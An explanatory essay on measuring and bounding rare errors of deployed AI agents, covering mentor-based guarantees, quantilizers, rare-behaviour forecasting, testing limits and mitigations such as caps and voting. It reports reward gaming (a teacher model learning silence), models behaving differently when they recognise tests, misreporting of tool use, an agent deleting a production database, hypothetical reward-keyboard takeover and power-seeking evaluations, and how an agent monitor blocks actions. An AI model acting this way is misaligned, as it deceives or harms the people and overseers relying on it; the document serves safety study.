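The agent's regret makes almost no difference if the mentor is poor, because both will almost certainly fail, but it accounts for most of the danger if the mentor is excellent. In the last row, the mentor has a 1% chance of failing and the agent has a 10% chance.

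Plaut and colleagues proved that the total regret, and not only the average per step, shrinks towards zero as the planned run gets longer. The agent has to be stricter about what counts as familiar on a longer run, so it must know the length in advance or use a standard trick to get around this. How fast the regret shrinks depends on how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. Cutting the main part of the bound on regret to a tenth takes a run 10,000 times as long if one number is enough, and 10^22 times as long if ten are needed. The researchers say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

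In this first version of regret, the mentor is judged on the situations that the agent gets into. An agent that flies into a storm, where even the mentor would probably crash, incurs little regret for what happens next. Plaut and colleagues therefore also compare two separate runs of *T* steps from the same starting place, one by the agent and one by the mentor. They prove that the average difference in reward per step still shrinks towards zero. This removes the problem with the car in the river, because the mentor would have kept driving.

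A promise to do no worse than a mentor doesn't make the mentor any safer. Suppose a run lasts up to ten million steps, and each step earns one point until a catastrophe ends the run. A mentor who causes a catastrophe once in a million steps will earn about one million points on average, out of a possible ten million. An agent that earns the same average has no regret relative to the mentor.

Plaut and colleagues' theorem applies even to a mentor with bad judgement, but it assumes that the mentor always gives the same answer in the same situation. A real person's mistakes are partly random, and the agent could learn to repeat one of them. If a tired mentor wrongly approves one unusual transaction, the agent may treat approval as the recommended action for every similar transaction, although the mentor would get the next one right.

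### The imaginary mentor in the comparison

All these theorems compare the agent with a mentor who takes as many actions as it does, which no human does. At a rate of one catastrophe per million decisions, the professional in the earlier example would have a 64% chance of completing a career without one. An employer who saw several such careers pass without a catastrophe might conclude that the person was a safe mentor. But if the agent takes ten million steps, the theorem compares it with someone who works about 23 such careers in a row and has a one in 22,000 chance of avoiding a catastrophe.

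The mentor in the theorem is a policy, a fixed rule for choosing actions, so fatigue doesn't affect it. If the person who answers the questions is always rested and attentive, the agent has to match that standard at every step, including the ten-millionth. That could be much better than the average performance of the staff it replaces, but the risk still adds up over many steps.

The theorems are also about a single agent with a single history. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies for 10,000 steps each, and each copy matches a mentor who causes a catastrophe once in a million steps. Each copy has a 99% chance of avoiding a catastrophe. If the copies fail independently, the chance that all of them avoid one is again 0.005%.

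Cohen and Hutter's bound has the same limitation. If one pessimistic agent has a 0.1% chance of causing an unprecedented event, the bound for a fleet of 1,000 agents is only that the chance of at least one doing so is no more than 100%. To keep the fleet's chance to 0.1%, the designers would have to reduce each agent's chance to one in a million, which requires far more pessimism. They could instead treat the whole fleet as one agent that controls 1,000 bodies. The theorem would then apply to the fleet, but the mentor would have to be someone who could safely control 1,000 bodies at once.

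### Guarantees that allow the agent to be worse

Some designs don't even guarantee that the agent will match its mentor. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed one called a *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. The designers start with a distribution over actions, such as the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely the human is to take each one. The agent ranks these actions by expected usefulness and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, such as the top 10% when *q* is 0.1.

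A quantilizer is meant to get better results than the human without the strange and dangerous plans that an agent might find by searching for the best possible action. Taylor proved that its expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of the original distribution, where *q* is the top fraction it chooses from. Choosing from the top 10% makes any action at most ten times as likely as before, so the average harm is at most ten times as large. The worst case occurs when every harmful action looks useful enough to be in the top 10%, and risky shortcuts often do look useful.

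If the human makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 actions, a quantilizer with a *q* of 0.1 could make one in every 1,000. Over ten million actions a day, that would be 10,000 serious mistakes instead of 1,000. To be sure of matching the human's total, the designers would need a distribution of actions ten times as safe.

Repetition can make the guarantee much weaker. Suppose a harmful plan takes six steps, and the human would take each one 10% of the time. The human would complete the plan once in a million attempts. If each harmful step looks like the most useful option available, a quantilizer that chooses from the top 10% at every step will complete the plan every time. The guarantee holds at each step, where the quantilizer is ten times as likely as the human to take the harmful action, but the quantilizer is a million times as likely to complete the plan. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers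 behave poorly in repeated games, and an AI agent that acts all day is in a similar position.

Chatbot developers use a related method. They first train a model to predict text that people wrote, then train it to earn reward, with a penalty for straying too far from the first version. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that a model can stay close to that first version and still behave unlike a person. In an unfamiliar situation, a good predictor has to give some probability to actions that no person would take, because it can't rule them out. An agent trained to earn reward can then choose those actions.

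To test this, they trained a language model to play a teacher in a written conversation, and rewarded it when the student, played by the original model, replied in a positive tone. The teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing back, and the scoring program gave an empty reply a middling score, which was apparently better than the teacher could reliably get by talking.

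The stricter of two limits on how far the agent could stray from the original model allowed it, roughly, to adopt any behaviour that the original model would show in one conversation in 22,000. The agent stayed silent only some of the time under that limit, and more consistently under the looser one. The researchers doubt that a real teacher would repeatedly ignore a student in even one conversation in 22,000. If they are right, the agent stayed within its limit only because the original model had overestimated how often people behave this way.

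One proposal is to replace the original model with the cautious imitation learner from 2022. An agent that stayed within a given distance of that learner would be at least as close to the real demonstrator, provided that the demonstrator's true policy remained on the learner's list of possible policies. But nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for a language model. Chatbots trained in the usual way therefore have no guarantee of doing even as well as a mentor, however closely they follow a model of human writing.

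### Errors that no person would make

The researchers are mainly worried about an agent that does something no person would do. Most of their theorems aren't meant to eliminate human error, so it would be unfair to reject them for failing to do so. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent is a good defence against one such failure, which Cohen's post describes. In the post, an agent receives its reward through a computer keyboard in Oxford and considers whether the reward depends on how satisfied the human operators are or only on which keys someone presses.

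An ordinary agent that believed the second explanation would have a reason to take over the keyboard, and perhaps much else, to make sure nobody pressed the wrong keys. The pessimistic agent takes both explanations seriously. Under the first, a takeover would leave the operators unsatisfied and bring little reward, so the agent keeps doing its job. No sensible mentor would demonstrate a takeover, so it is easy to accept here that the mentor would never cause the event.

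A human error rate is not a useful benchmark for failures that people never commit. If no human clerk has ever tried to seize control of the payroll system, the human rate is zero, and an agent that tried it even once in ten million actions would exceed that rate. For such failures, a proof that the agent won't do what its mentor would never do is more valuable than a measurement of its ordinary mistakes.

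The theorems also set a minimum standard for the agent's performance, not a prediction of it. The agent that learns to choose heads earns more than its mentor, and an agent could learn to avoid ordinary mistakes in the same way if its reward reflected them accurately. An agent with a mentor-relative guarantee might therefore be much safer than its mentor, but an operator would need the agent's record to show this, because the theorems don't guarantee it.

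The most direct way to strengthen the promise is to choose a better mentor. The mentor can be any trusted policy, not just a person who used to do the job. If the agent rarely asks for help, the operator may be able to afford a rested specialist with plenty of time and a colleague to check each answer. The guarantee is then relative to that careful process. For a 99% chance of getting through ten million steps without a catastrophe, even an agent with zero regret needs a mentor who causes one at most once in a billion steps, a rate too low to confirm by checking a few thousand answers.

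## Setting a tolerable error rate and testing whether it is met

An operator doesn't have to take its standard from an employee or a mentor. It can decide how many errors of a given severity the whole deployment may cause in a year, then work backwards. If the limit is *B* errors and the system takes *N* actions, then:

tolerable rate = *B* / *N*

The system in the earlier example takes 10 million actions a day, or 3.65 billion a year. If its operator will accept one serious error a year, the tolerable rate is 1 in 3.65 billion actions. The professional's rate of 1 in 10,000 is 365,000 times as high.

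### Choosing the limit

The limit can come from several places, and the resulting rates differ enormously:

| Reason for the limit | Limit at 10 million actions a day | Tolerable rate |
|---|---|---|
| People would have made this many errors in the same work | 1,000 a day | 1 in 10,000 |
| The appeals office can correct this many | 100 a day | 1 in 100,000 |
| Each error is a disaster, but a rare one is bearable | 1 a year | 1 in 3.65 billion |
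| The operator wants a 99% chance of a year without any | 1 in 100 years | 1 in 365 billion |

The standard "no worse than a human" is therefore a special case in which the limit on errors equals the number people would have made. The tolerable error rate then equals the human rate only if every AI action replaces a human one.

A limit of one error a year would be far too strict for the insurance claims system, where an error costs $20,000 and the decisions bring in $50 million a day. It is more suitable for errors that kill people. Most operators will need a separate limit for each level of severity. Because the limit is an average, a system that just meets a limit of one error a year still has a 63% chance of making at least one in any given year, if errors are independent.

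A fixed limit on total errors also treats large and small operators differently. A company with a tenth of the volume is allowed ten times the error rate, so each of its customers may face a greater risk. A large company could split its system into ten products and claim a separate limit for each. A regulator could avoid both problems by setting one limit for the whole industry and dividing it in proportion to volume, so that every company has the same tolerable rate.

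### How aviation arrived at one in a billion

Aircraft designers have worked backwards from an acceptable accident rate for decades. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which advises manufacturers on how to get airliner designs approved, traces the best-known number in the field to British regulators' work on Concorde in the 1960s. They reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours.
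2. About 10% of them resulted from the design of the aircraft's systems, so all such failures together should cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours.
3. Analysing every hazard to check that total was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic system failures. An equal share for each was one in a billion flight hours.

The FAA began assigning probabilities to system failures in 1982, when designers were adding more safety-critical systems to each aircraft. The agency mainly wanted to keep the added systems from raising the chance of a catastrophic accident. If the total risk has to stay the same, each system must become safer as the number of systems grows, and the same is true of AI actions.

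A catastrophic failure, which usually means losing the aircraft and several lives, must be "extremely improbable". The FAA defines this in numbers and also in words, as a failure that nobody should expect in the entire operating life of all aircraft of that type. Its terms match those of the European regulator, EASA.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that a rate of one failure per billion flight hours gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. The fleet would fly about 100 million hours in that time.

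| Severity of one type of failure | Typical effect | Highest rate per flight hour | Expected total in 100 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Major | Distress and possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | 10 |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | 0.1 |

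An aircraft with 100 possible catastrophic failures, each exactly as likely as the limit allows, would have an average of 10 such accidents in those 100 million hours. The FAA says that its numbers are not goals for accident rates, and that manufacturers shouldn't rely on them alone. Aircraft must be designed so that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, almost regardless of how unlikely that failure is. A calculated rate of one in a billion also isn't enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

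The verbal definition is also stricter than the number for a very large fleet. If a type of aircraft flew a billion hours, one failure would be expected at the permitted rate, so the failure would no longer be "extremely improbable". An AI operator should adopt the verbal definition, because an AI system's exposure can grow tenfold and a fixed rate would then allow ten times as many failures.

### What doesn't carry over to AI

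Because a manufacturer can't fly an aircraft for a billion hours before selling it, engineers measure how often the parts fail and calculate how often a dangerous combination of failures will occur. If two independent parts each fail once in about 30,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. The FAA expects manufacturers to look for shared causes, such as a fire or a maintenance mistake, that could make both parts fail together.

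This method requires a list of what can go wrong. An aircraft manufacturer goes through each function, such as braking, and asks what would happen if it failed. A general-purpose chatbot has no such list of functions. In 2025, OpenAI found one of its models using a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, a fault few people would have thought to list as a hazard.

Aircraft also change slowly. The FAA still uses the probabilities from the Concorde programme, and a manufacturer that modifies an approved aircraft has to assess how the change affects safety. Littlewood and Strigini explain that engineers gain confidence in a new design by changing as little as possible from one with a good record. AI companies replace their models every few months, and retraining can change a model's behaviour on tasks that the developers didn't intend to affect.

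Flight hours are also much alike, because the manufacturer specifies the conditions in which the aircraft may fly and passengers don't look for ways to make it fail. People can ask a chatbot anything, and some deliberately try to break it.

Littlewood and Strigini note that aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours excluded software faults. For complex systems, the FAA relies largely on evidence that the manufacturer specified, built and checked the system carefully. The aviation precedent therefore supports setting a limit on the total, but it doesn't provide a way to show that an AI model meets one.

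### How many clean trials it takes

The most obvious way to check a rate is to run the system many times and count the errors. Suppose it completes *n* independent trials without one. If its true error rate were *p*, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about e^(−*np*). This chance is 5% when *np* is about 3, so:

95% upper bound on the error rate ≈ 3 / *n*

If a system makes no errors on n independent test cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A system with an error rate above this bound would have had less than a 5% chance of passing the test.

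| Trials without an error | Upper bound on the error rate | Errors a year at that rate, with 10 million actions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 11 million |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 365,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 11,000 |
| 1 billion | 3 in 1 billion | 11 |
| 11 billion | 2.7 in 10 billion | 1 |

An operator therefore needs 30,000 error-free trials to show that its system matches the professional. To show that the system makes no more than one serious error a year, the operator needs 11 billion error-free trials, which is three years of operation at full volume. A single error during this second test would raise the number of trials needed to about 17 billion.

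Many good systems would fail such a test. A system that averaged one error a year, which is the limit, would have only a 5% chance of getting through three years without any. To have a 95% chance of passing, a system would need an error rate about 58 times lower than the limit.

Somebody also has to check the answers. If a person spent a minute on each, 11 billion answers would take 183 million hours, or about 2,600 working lives. An automated judge would be much faster, but if it wrongly flagged one correct answer in 10,000, people would still have 1.1 million false alarms to investigate. It could also miss real errors, which would make a clean result much weaker evidence that the error rate is tolerable.

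The three-year figure doesn't depend on volume. To confirm a limit of one error a year, an operator needs three times as many clean trials as the number of actions the system takes in a year. But volume determines whether the operator can run those trials in advance. A system that takes 50 actions a day needs only about 55,000 trials, which many copies could finish in an afternoon and a small team could check within a few months. An operator that completes 11 million clean trials can justify about 10,000 actions a day at the same limit.

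The rule also assumes that trials are independent. That isn't true of the system described earlier, which usually makes no errors but occasionally makes a million in a day. Ten million of its actions on one day provide little more evidence than one action, so the operator should count days rather than actions. Three years without an error contain 1,095 days, so the upper bound on the chance of a million-error day is 3 in 1,095, or about one such day a year. The system could therefore pass the 11-billion-trial test and still make a million errors the following year.

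### Why testing can't reach very low rates

In 1993, Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion about conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a flight system that should have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. At that rate, one copy running continuously would take about 1.1 million years on average to fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, the test would still take 114 years.

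Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that act rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing is enough. If it receives one input an hour, testing takes nearly 32 years. They thought the exception had little practical value, because systems that act rarely usually do more work on each input, and testers need time to judge the answers. Both problems apply to AI agents that work on a task for hours.

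Finding and fixing errors during the test brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini give data from tests of a military-style command and control system, in which programmers fixed a fault after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and those that remain are harder to find and contribute less to the error rate. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

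A fix can introduce a new fault, so the program's record from before the fix is no longer reliable evidence about the repaired version. This is a greater problem for AI, because a fix often means retraining the model, and nobody can fully predict a model's behaviour from its design. An operator that retrains its model every six months will never complete a three-year test of any version.

Littlewood and Strigini also ask what someone with no prior opinion should expect after a period without failures. In their analysis, the chance that a program will run for a further time *t* after running without failure for a time *t*₀ is:

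*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After a clean period, the chance of another of the same length is thus only 50%. After three clean years, the chance of an error in the next year would be 25%. Someone who wants to be much more confident needs other evidence, such as a simple design or a long record with similar systems.

An AI company's good record with earlier models provides some of this evidence, but not much. If all *n* earlier models met the standard, and we knew nothing about the company beforehand, the chance that the next one will meet it is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still 1 in 12, or about 8%. The calculation also assumes that the company has confirmed that the earlier models met the standard, which poses the same problem as confirming it for the new one.

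An operator can still have good reasons to set a limit of at most one serious error a year, even if it can't prove that it has met that limit. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic systems, recommends statistical testing while acknowledging that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate such high reliability. A company that cites an error-free test of a few thousand cases as proof that it meets such a low limit is claiming far more than the test can support.

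### Replaying real conversations

An operator can measure the more common errors under realistic conditions before worrying about very rare ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to do this. The company takes past conversations, removes the old model's last reply, and has the new model write another. It then counts how often the new replies contain misbehavior.

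OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations and compared its predicted rates of 20 kinds of bad behaviour, including lying about the use of tools, with the real rates after release. For one of the models, GPT-5.4 Thinking, it registered the predictions in advance. Half of all the predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate, but the worst were wrong by a factor of about ten.

Replaying real traffic also makes it harder for a model to detect that it is being tested. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, but it recognised conventional evaluations almost every time. If a model behaves better when it classifies a conversation as a test, a conventional evaluation could understate its error rate in use.

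OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At 10 million messages a day, behaviour at that rate would occur 50 times a day. The limit of one error a year requires a rate about 18,000 times lower. OpenAI therefore still uses targeted tests and tries to provoke the worst failures. These methods can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it will happen.

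The published results are rates per message, so readers have to find the number of messages elsewhere to work out how many people a fault will affect. Outsiders can estimate the rates from public data, but less accurately. When OpenAI replaced its private data with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the average error of its predictions rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

### Forecasting errors too rare to appear in a test

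A test that records only whether each answer was good or bad doesn't show how likely a bad answer was. Two questions may both get good answers, although one has a one-in-a-billion chance of a bad answer and the other has one in a hundred. In their paper on rare behaviours, Jones and colleagues use this difference to predict failures that haven't happened yet.

The researchers call the chance that a particular query produces the bad behaviour its *elicitation probability*. They can estimate it by asking the model the same question many times. For a fixed harmful sentence, they could work out the probability with less computation, because a language model calculates a probability for every possible next word, and these give the probability of the whole sentence.

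They forecast three quantities for a deployment of *n* queries:

- *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among the *n* queries. It measures how well the most effective attack will work.
- *Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a chosen level, such as 50%.
- *Aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one bad answer if the model answers each query once.

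All three depend on the most dangerous queries, which a small test probably won't contain. Hydrologists have a similar problem when they estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels. Like them, Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes how the highest values in a sample grow with its size.

Their method first converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score:

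score = −ln(−ln *p*)

The score rises with *p*. For many distributions, the share of queries above a very high score *s* follows an approximately straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale:

ln(share of queries above *s*) ≈ *as* + *b*

Here *a* is negative, because fewer queries exceed a higher score. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of *n* queries, they calculate the score that only one query in *n* should exceed, −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*, and convert it back into a probability.

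For example, suppose that the worst query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a serious error, and the worst in 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. The number of zeros in the odds has fallen by a third, from six to four. On a straight line, it falls by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold:

| Number of queries | Forecast for the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1 million |
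| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 million | 1 in 15 |

An ordinary test of 1,000 queries, with one answer to each, would almost certainly find no errors. But if the line continued, the average error rate over all queries would be about 1.3 in a million, or 13 errors in a day of 10 million actions. More than 90% of those errors would come from queries too rare to expect in a test of 1,000. The operator would learn from a small, error-free test that its system was likely to make almost 5,000 times as many errors as a limit of one a year allows.

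### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main tests, Jones and colleagues had an AI model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They tested two 2024 versions of Anthropic's Claude and the base models behind them.

The forecast of worst-query risk was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a company to release an unsafe model.

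The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were within one order of magnitude, the others must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. Many of the probabilities were so small that such errors hardly mattered in absolute terms, but very small probabilities matter to an operator with billions of queries. The average error fell by 0.68 orders of magnitude when the researchers used 1,000 test queries instead of 100.

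Researchers used tests of 1,000 queries to forecast aggregate risk in deployments of up to 500,000 queries. Their forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, about half the error of a simpler method.

These tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, but a model can express the same dangerous information in many ways. In a smaller experiment, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku each question at least 100 times and counted any answer that contained a key piece of information. The forecasts of worst-query risk were much closer, off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. When the worst query's probability rose from below 50% in the test to above 50% in the larger set, the method predicted this 75% of the time.

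They also tested whether a business customer's instructions could lead a model to choose to seek power or resist being shut down. With 100,000 sets of instructions, the forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. But the model was answering multiple-choice questions, and its answers may not show what it would do as an agent.

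No deployment in the study was more than 1,000 times as large as its test. The system in the example takes 3.65 million times as many actions in a year as a test of 1,000 actions. Jones and colleagues think that extending the line to billions of queries needs only slightly more extrapolation on the graph. That seems optimistic, because a small error in the slope causes a larger forecast error the further the line is extended, and nobody has checked the forecasts at that scale. A forecast that a system will exceed its limit is a good reason to delay a release, but a forecast that it will stay within a limit of one error a year is a much weaker reason to go ahead.

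### Measuring the chance of a bad answer

The forecasts can only be as good as the elicitation probabilities behind them, which take many samples to measure when bad answers are rare. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much testing each question once can miss. The researchers asked five small safety-trained models 313 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when asked each one once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per question.

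To avoid so much sampling, they altered the model's internal activity to make it more willing to comply with harmful requests. They then sampled answers from this unsafe version and corrected for the change, a technique called importance sampling. Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer 20% of the time, and each of these answers is 2,000 times as likely as it would be from the original model. Out of 500 answers, about 100 will be harmful. Each counts as 1/2,000 of an answer, so together they count as 0.05 harmful answers out of 500, and the estimate for the original model is 1 in 10,000. In 500 answers from the original model, the researchers would most likely see no harmful ones.

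In experiments by Angell and colleagues, this method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They also found that rewording a question, without any attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. So an operator can't assume that the result for one wording holds for the other ways people will ask the question.

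Importance sampling of this kind requires access to the model's internals, which customers of AI companies usually don't have. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents a method that estimates the probability of rare behaviours without that access and identifies the kinds of prompt that cause them.

### When the test leaves out a rare kind of query

Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as the deployment queries, as if the test were a small random sample of future use. A company can approximate this by sampling its recent traffic or running a small public trial. But users find new uses for a more capable model, and attackers change their methods when the old ones stop working. A forecast based on last month's queries could then be badly wrong, even if the company fitted the line carefully.

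A true random sample can also mislead. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) imagine that one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to do something it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none of them, while a deployment of 10 billion would contain about 100. If these prompts differ in kind from the rest, the test scores provide no information about them, and the line describes only the ordinary prompts.

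To see whether this happens in practice, they used toxic prompts from WildChat and forecast how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The worst-case forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. In one example, they used a test of 250 prompts to forecast the worst case among 2,050, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

In the original study, by contrast, 34% of forecasts were too low. Schwarzer and Niekum show mathematically that random noise in the method usually pushes forecasts too high, while missing a kind of prompt pushes them too low. An AI model wrote all the queries in the original study, following the same instructions for each topic, so they may have been more alike than the prompts real people write. An operator should expect real traffic to include more unexpected prompts.

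No forecasting method can recover information that the test doesn't contain, so Schwarzer and Niekum tried changing the model instead of the method. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test and a large simulated deployment, made a forecast from the test, and trained the model to reduce the forecast's error. In one experiment, the model had to keep a password secret. A typical test of 44 prompts contained none of the strongest attacks, while the simulated deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. This training reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for ordinary safety training.

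A model can also become more predictable by becoming worse. In an early version of the experiment, the forecasts improved while the model's highest chance of revealing the password rose from about 11% to more than 50%. The researchers prevented this by blocking changes that would make the model riskier on any training prompt.

The researchers have tried the method only on models much smaller than the leading ones. It also requires examples of the rare prompts during training, and they tested it only on new prompts of the same kinds. It could help a company that knows which attacks to fear but can't include them in every small test. It doesn't protect against kinds of queries nobody has thought of, and in a deployment that handles billions of queries, the one serious error a year may come from one of those.

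## Lowering the total: fewer actions, independent checks and asking for help

An operator whose system makes too many errors can have the system take fewer actions, make each error less harmful or add checks that lower the error rate, all without waiting for a better model. The operator can also have the system pass difficult decisions to people or take no action on them. All of these measures have drawbacks, and some work much less well than you would expect from the arithmetic.

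### Caps, staged release and automatic stops

If an operator can accept *B* errors a day and the error rate is *p*, the system can take at most *B*/*p* actions a day. For the appeals office described earlier, which can correct 100 errors a day, the cap is a million decisions a day. The cap also gives up the benefit of every decision it prevents, so it makes sense to cap only the actions that can do serious harm. It has to cover the whole fleet, because a separate cap for each copy allows the total to grow with the number of copies.

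A cap can limit the damage from a fault that nobody foresaw. The SEC criticised the trading firm Knight Capital for having no control that compared the orders leaving its software with the orders coming in. The software sent about 19,000 orders to the market for each customer order. A limit of 100 per customer order would have stopped the software after at most 21,200 orders, about as many as it sent every 14 seconds.

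Operators can also limit exposure temporarily, while they find out whether a new version works. Google says changes to programs or their settings trigger most of its incidents. Its *Canarying Releases* describes how engineers give a new version a small share of real traffic and compare it with the old one before expanding its use. If the new version fails on 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, 1% of all requests fail.

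Staged release would help with the system described earlier, which usually makes no errors but occasionally makes a million in a day. If a faulty update caused the errors and only 5% of the copies had received it, there would be about 50,000 errors instead. But staging doesn't protect against an attack that works on both the old and new versions.

A small trial also reveals only fairly common errors. If a system takes 10 million actions a day, a new version given 5% of the traffic takes 500,000 of them. An error rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce 50 errors a day, which the operator could spot by looking at the new version separately. At a rate of 1 in 3.65 billion, the first error would take 20 years to appear, on average.

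Automatic stops limit how much an agent can do after something has gone wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for its coding agent. In auto mode, a separate AI check blocks actions that look dangerous. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and ask the user. The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's test, so an agent would reach 20 mistaken blocks after about 5,000 harmless actions.

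Stopping the system is useless if the check doesn't detect the errors, and it comes too late if one command does all the damage. Stopping can itself be dangerous, for example when a car is in the fast lane of a motorway.

### Making errors reversible

Claude Code can edit files inside a user's project without going through the AI check, because programmers keep earlier versions and can review the changes. Anthropic reserves the check for actions with more potential for harm. An operator that makes an action easy to undo can therefore skip checking it.

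A delay before an action takes effect gives people time to cancel it. As in the PocketOS case, the delay helps only if it covers the interface the agent uses. Abdelwahab explains that the hosting company, Railway, had already protected most of the screens people click through, but agents tend to use the programming interface. An AI system that takes over a person's work may therefore bypass the safeguards that made the person's error rate tolerable.

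A backup protects against an agent's errors only if the agent does not have the access to delete it. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the PocketOS backups were on the same storage volume as the live data.

Delays help only when someone notices the error in time. If staff spot 90% of wrong deletions within 48 hours, permanent losses fall to a tenth, but the delay achieves almost nothing if nobody looks at the records until an annual audit. Delays also take up storage and time, and some actions, such as sending an ambulance, can't wait. Others, such as revealing a secret, can't be undone, so any delay has to come before them.

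### Majority votes

Several copies of a model can make the same decision and go with the majority. For a yes-or-no decision, if each of three copies errs independently with probability *p*, the majority is wrong when two or three of them err:

majority error rate = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

With an error rate of 1%, the majority errs about 0.03% of the time. But suppose a tenth of the errors are shared, so that every copy is wrong on the same 0.1% of decisions. No number of copies can then bring the rate below 0.1%. For 10 million decisions a day, the totals are:

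| Copies voting | Errors a day, all independent | Errors a day, a tenth shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 | 2,980 | 12,400 |
| 5 | 99 | 10,100 |
| An unlimited number | 0 | 10,000 |

In 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed an early version of this idea, which he called *reliability amplification*. He wanted to combine many weak agents into a stronger one, and saw that this would create more opportunities for failure. If ten agents each have a 1% chance of going badly wrong, and one failure spoils the result, the combination fails almost 10% of the time.

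Christiano's remedy was to have three agents discuss the problem, each propose an action, and then vote on which proposals they approve of. Two of the three would rarely be bad at once. If only one was bad, the result would depend on whether the other two could recognise a good proposal better than chance.

He also explained why this is harder than repeating a calculation. A problem may have 99 good answers and one bad one, so three good agents may all answer differently. If they can't tell which answers are good, the error rate stays at 1%. In a long task, an agent may also choose a step as part of a plan that the others don't know, so they can't carry on if that agent fails. Discussion also takes time away from the problem.

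Voting can even raise the error rate. If each of three copies has a 60% chance of being wrong on a hard question, their majority answer has a 65% chance of being wrong.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Voting worked in the million-move puzzle described earlier because the copies' errors were mostly random. On other tasks, running the same model again helps much less. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions were correct. When one model judged the same item repeatedly, the median correlation was 1.00, meaning it made almost the same errors every time. A majority of three runs was hardly better than one.

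*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) had models vote on behalf of people. Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of the people, so extra runs could not correct its errors. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested models on legal documents. Voting with three differently prompted calls cost about three times as much as one call and raised accuracy by only 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points in the main comparison.

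Using different models helps more, but they also share errors. Li and Hai found an average correlation of about 0.6 between openly available models from different families. For identical voters with error rate *p* and correlation *r*, they give the error rate that remains with an unlimited number of voters:

lowest error rate = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(1 − *p*) / √*r*)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and *r* measures how closely the models' underlying judgements agree, not how often their errors coincide. With *r* at 0.6, voting could at best reduce a 20% error rate to about 14%, and a 1% error rate to about 0.13%. The second result is close to the 0.1% floor in the example above, but many of the models tested had error rates well above 1%.

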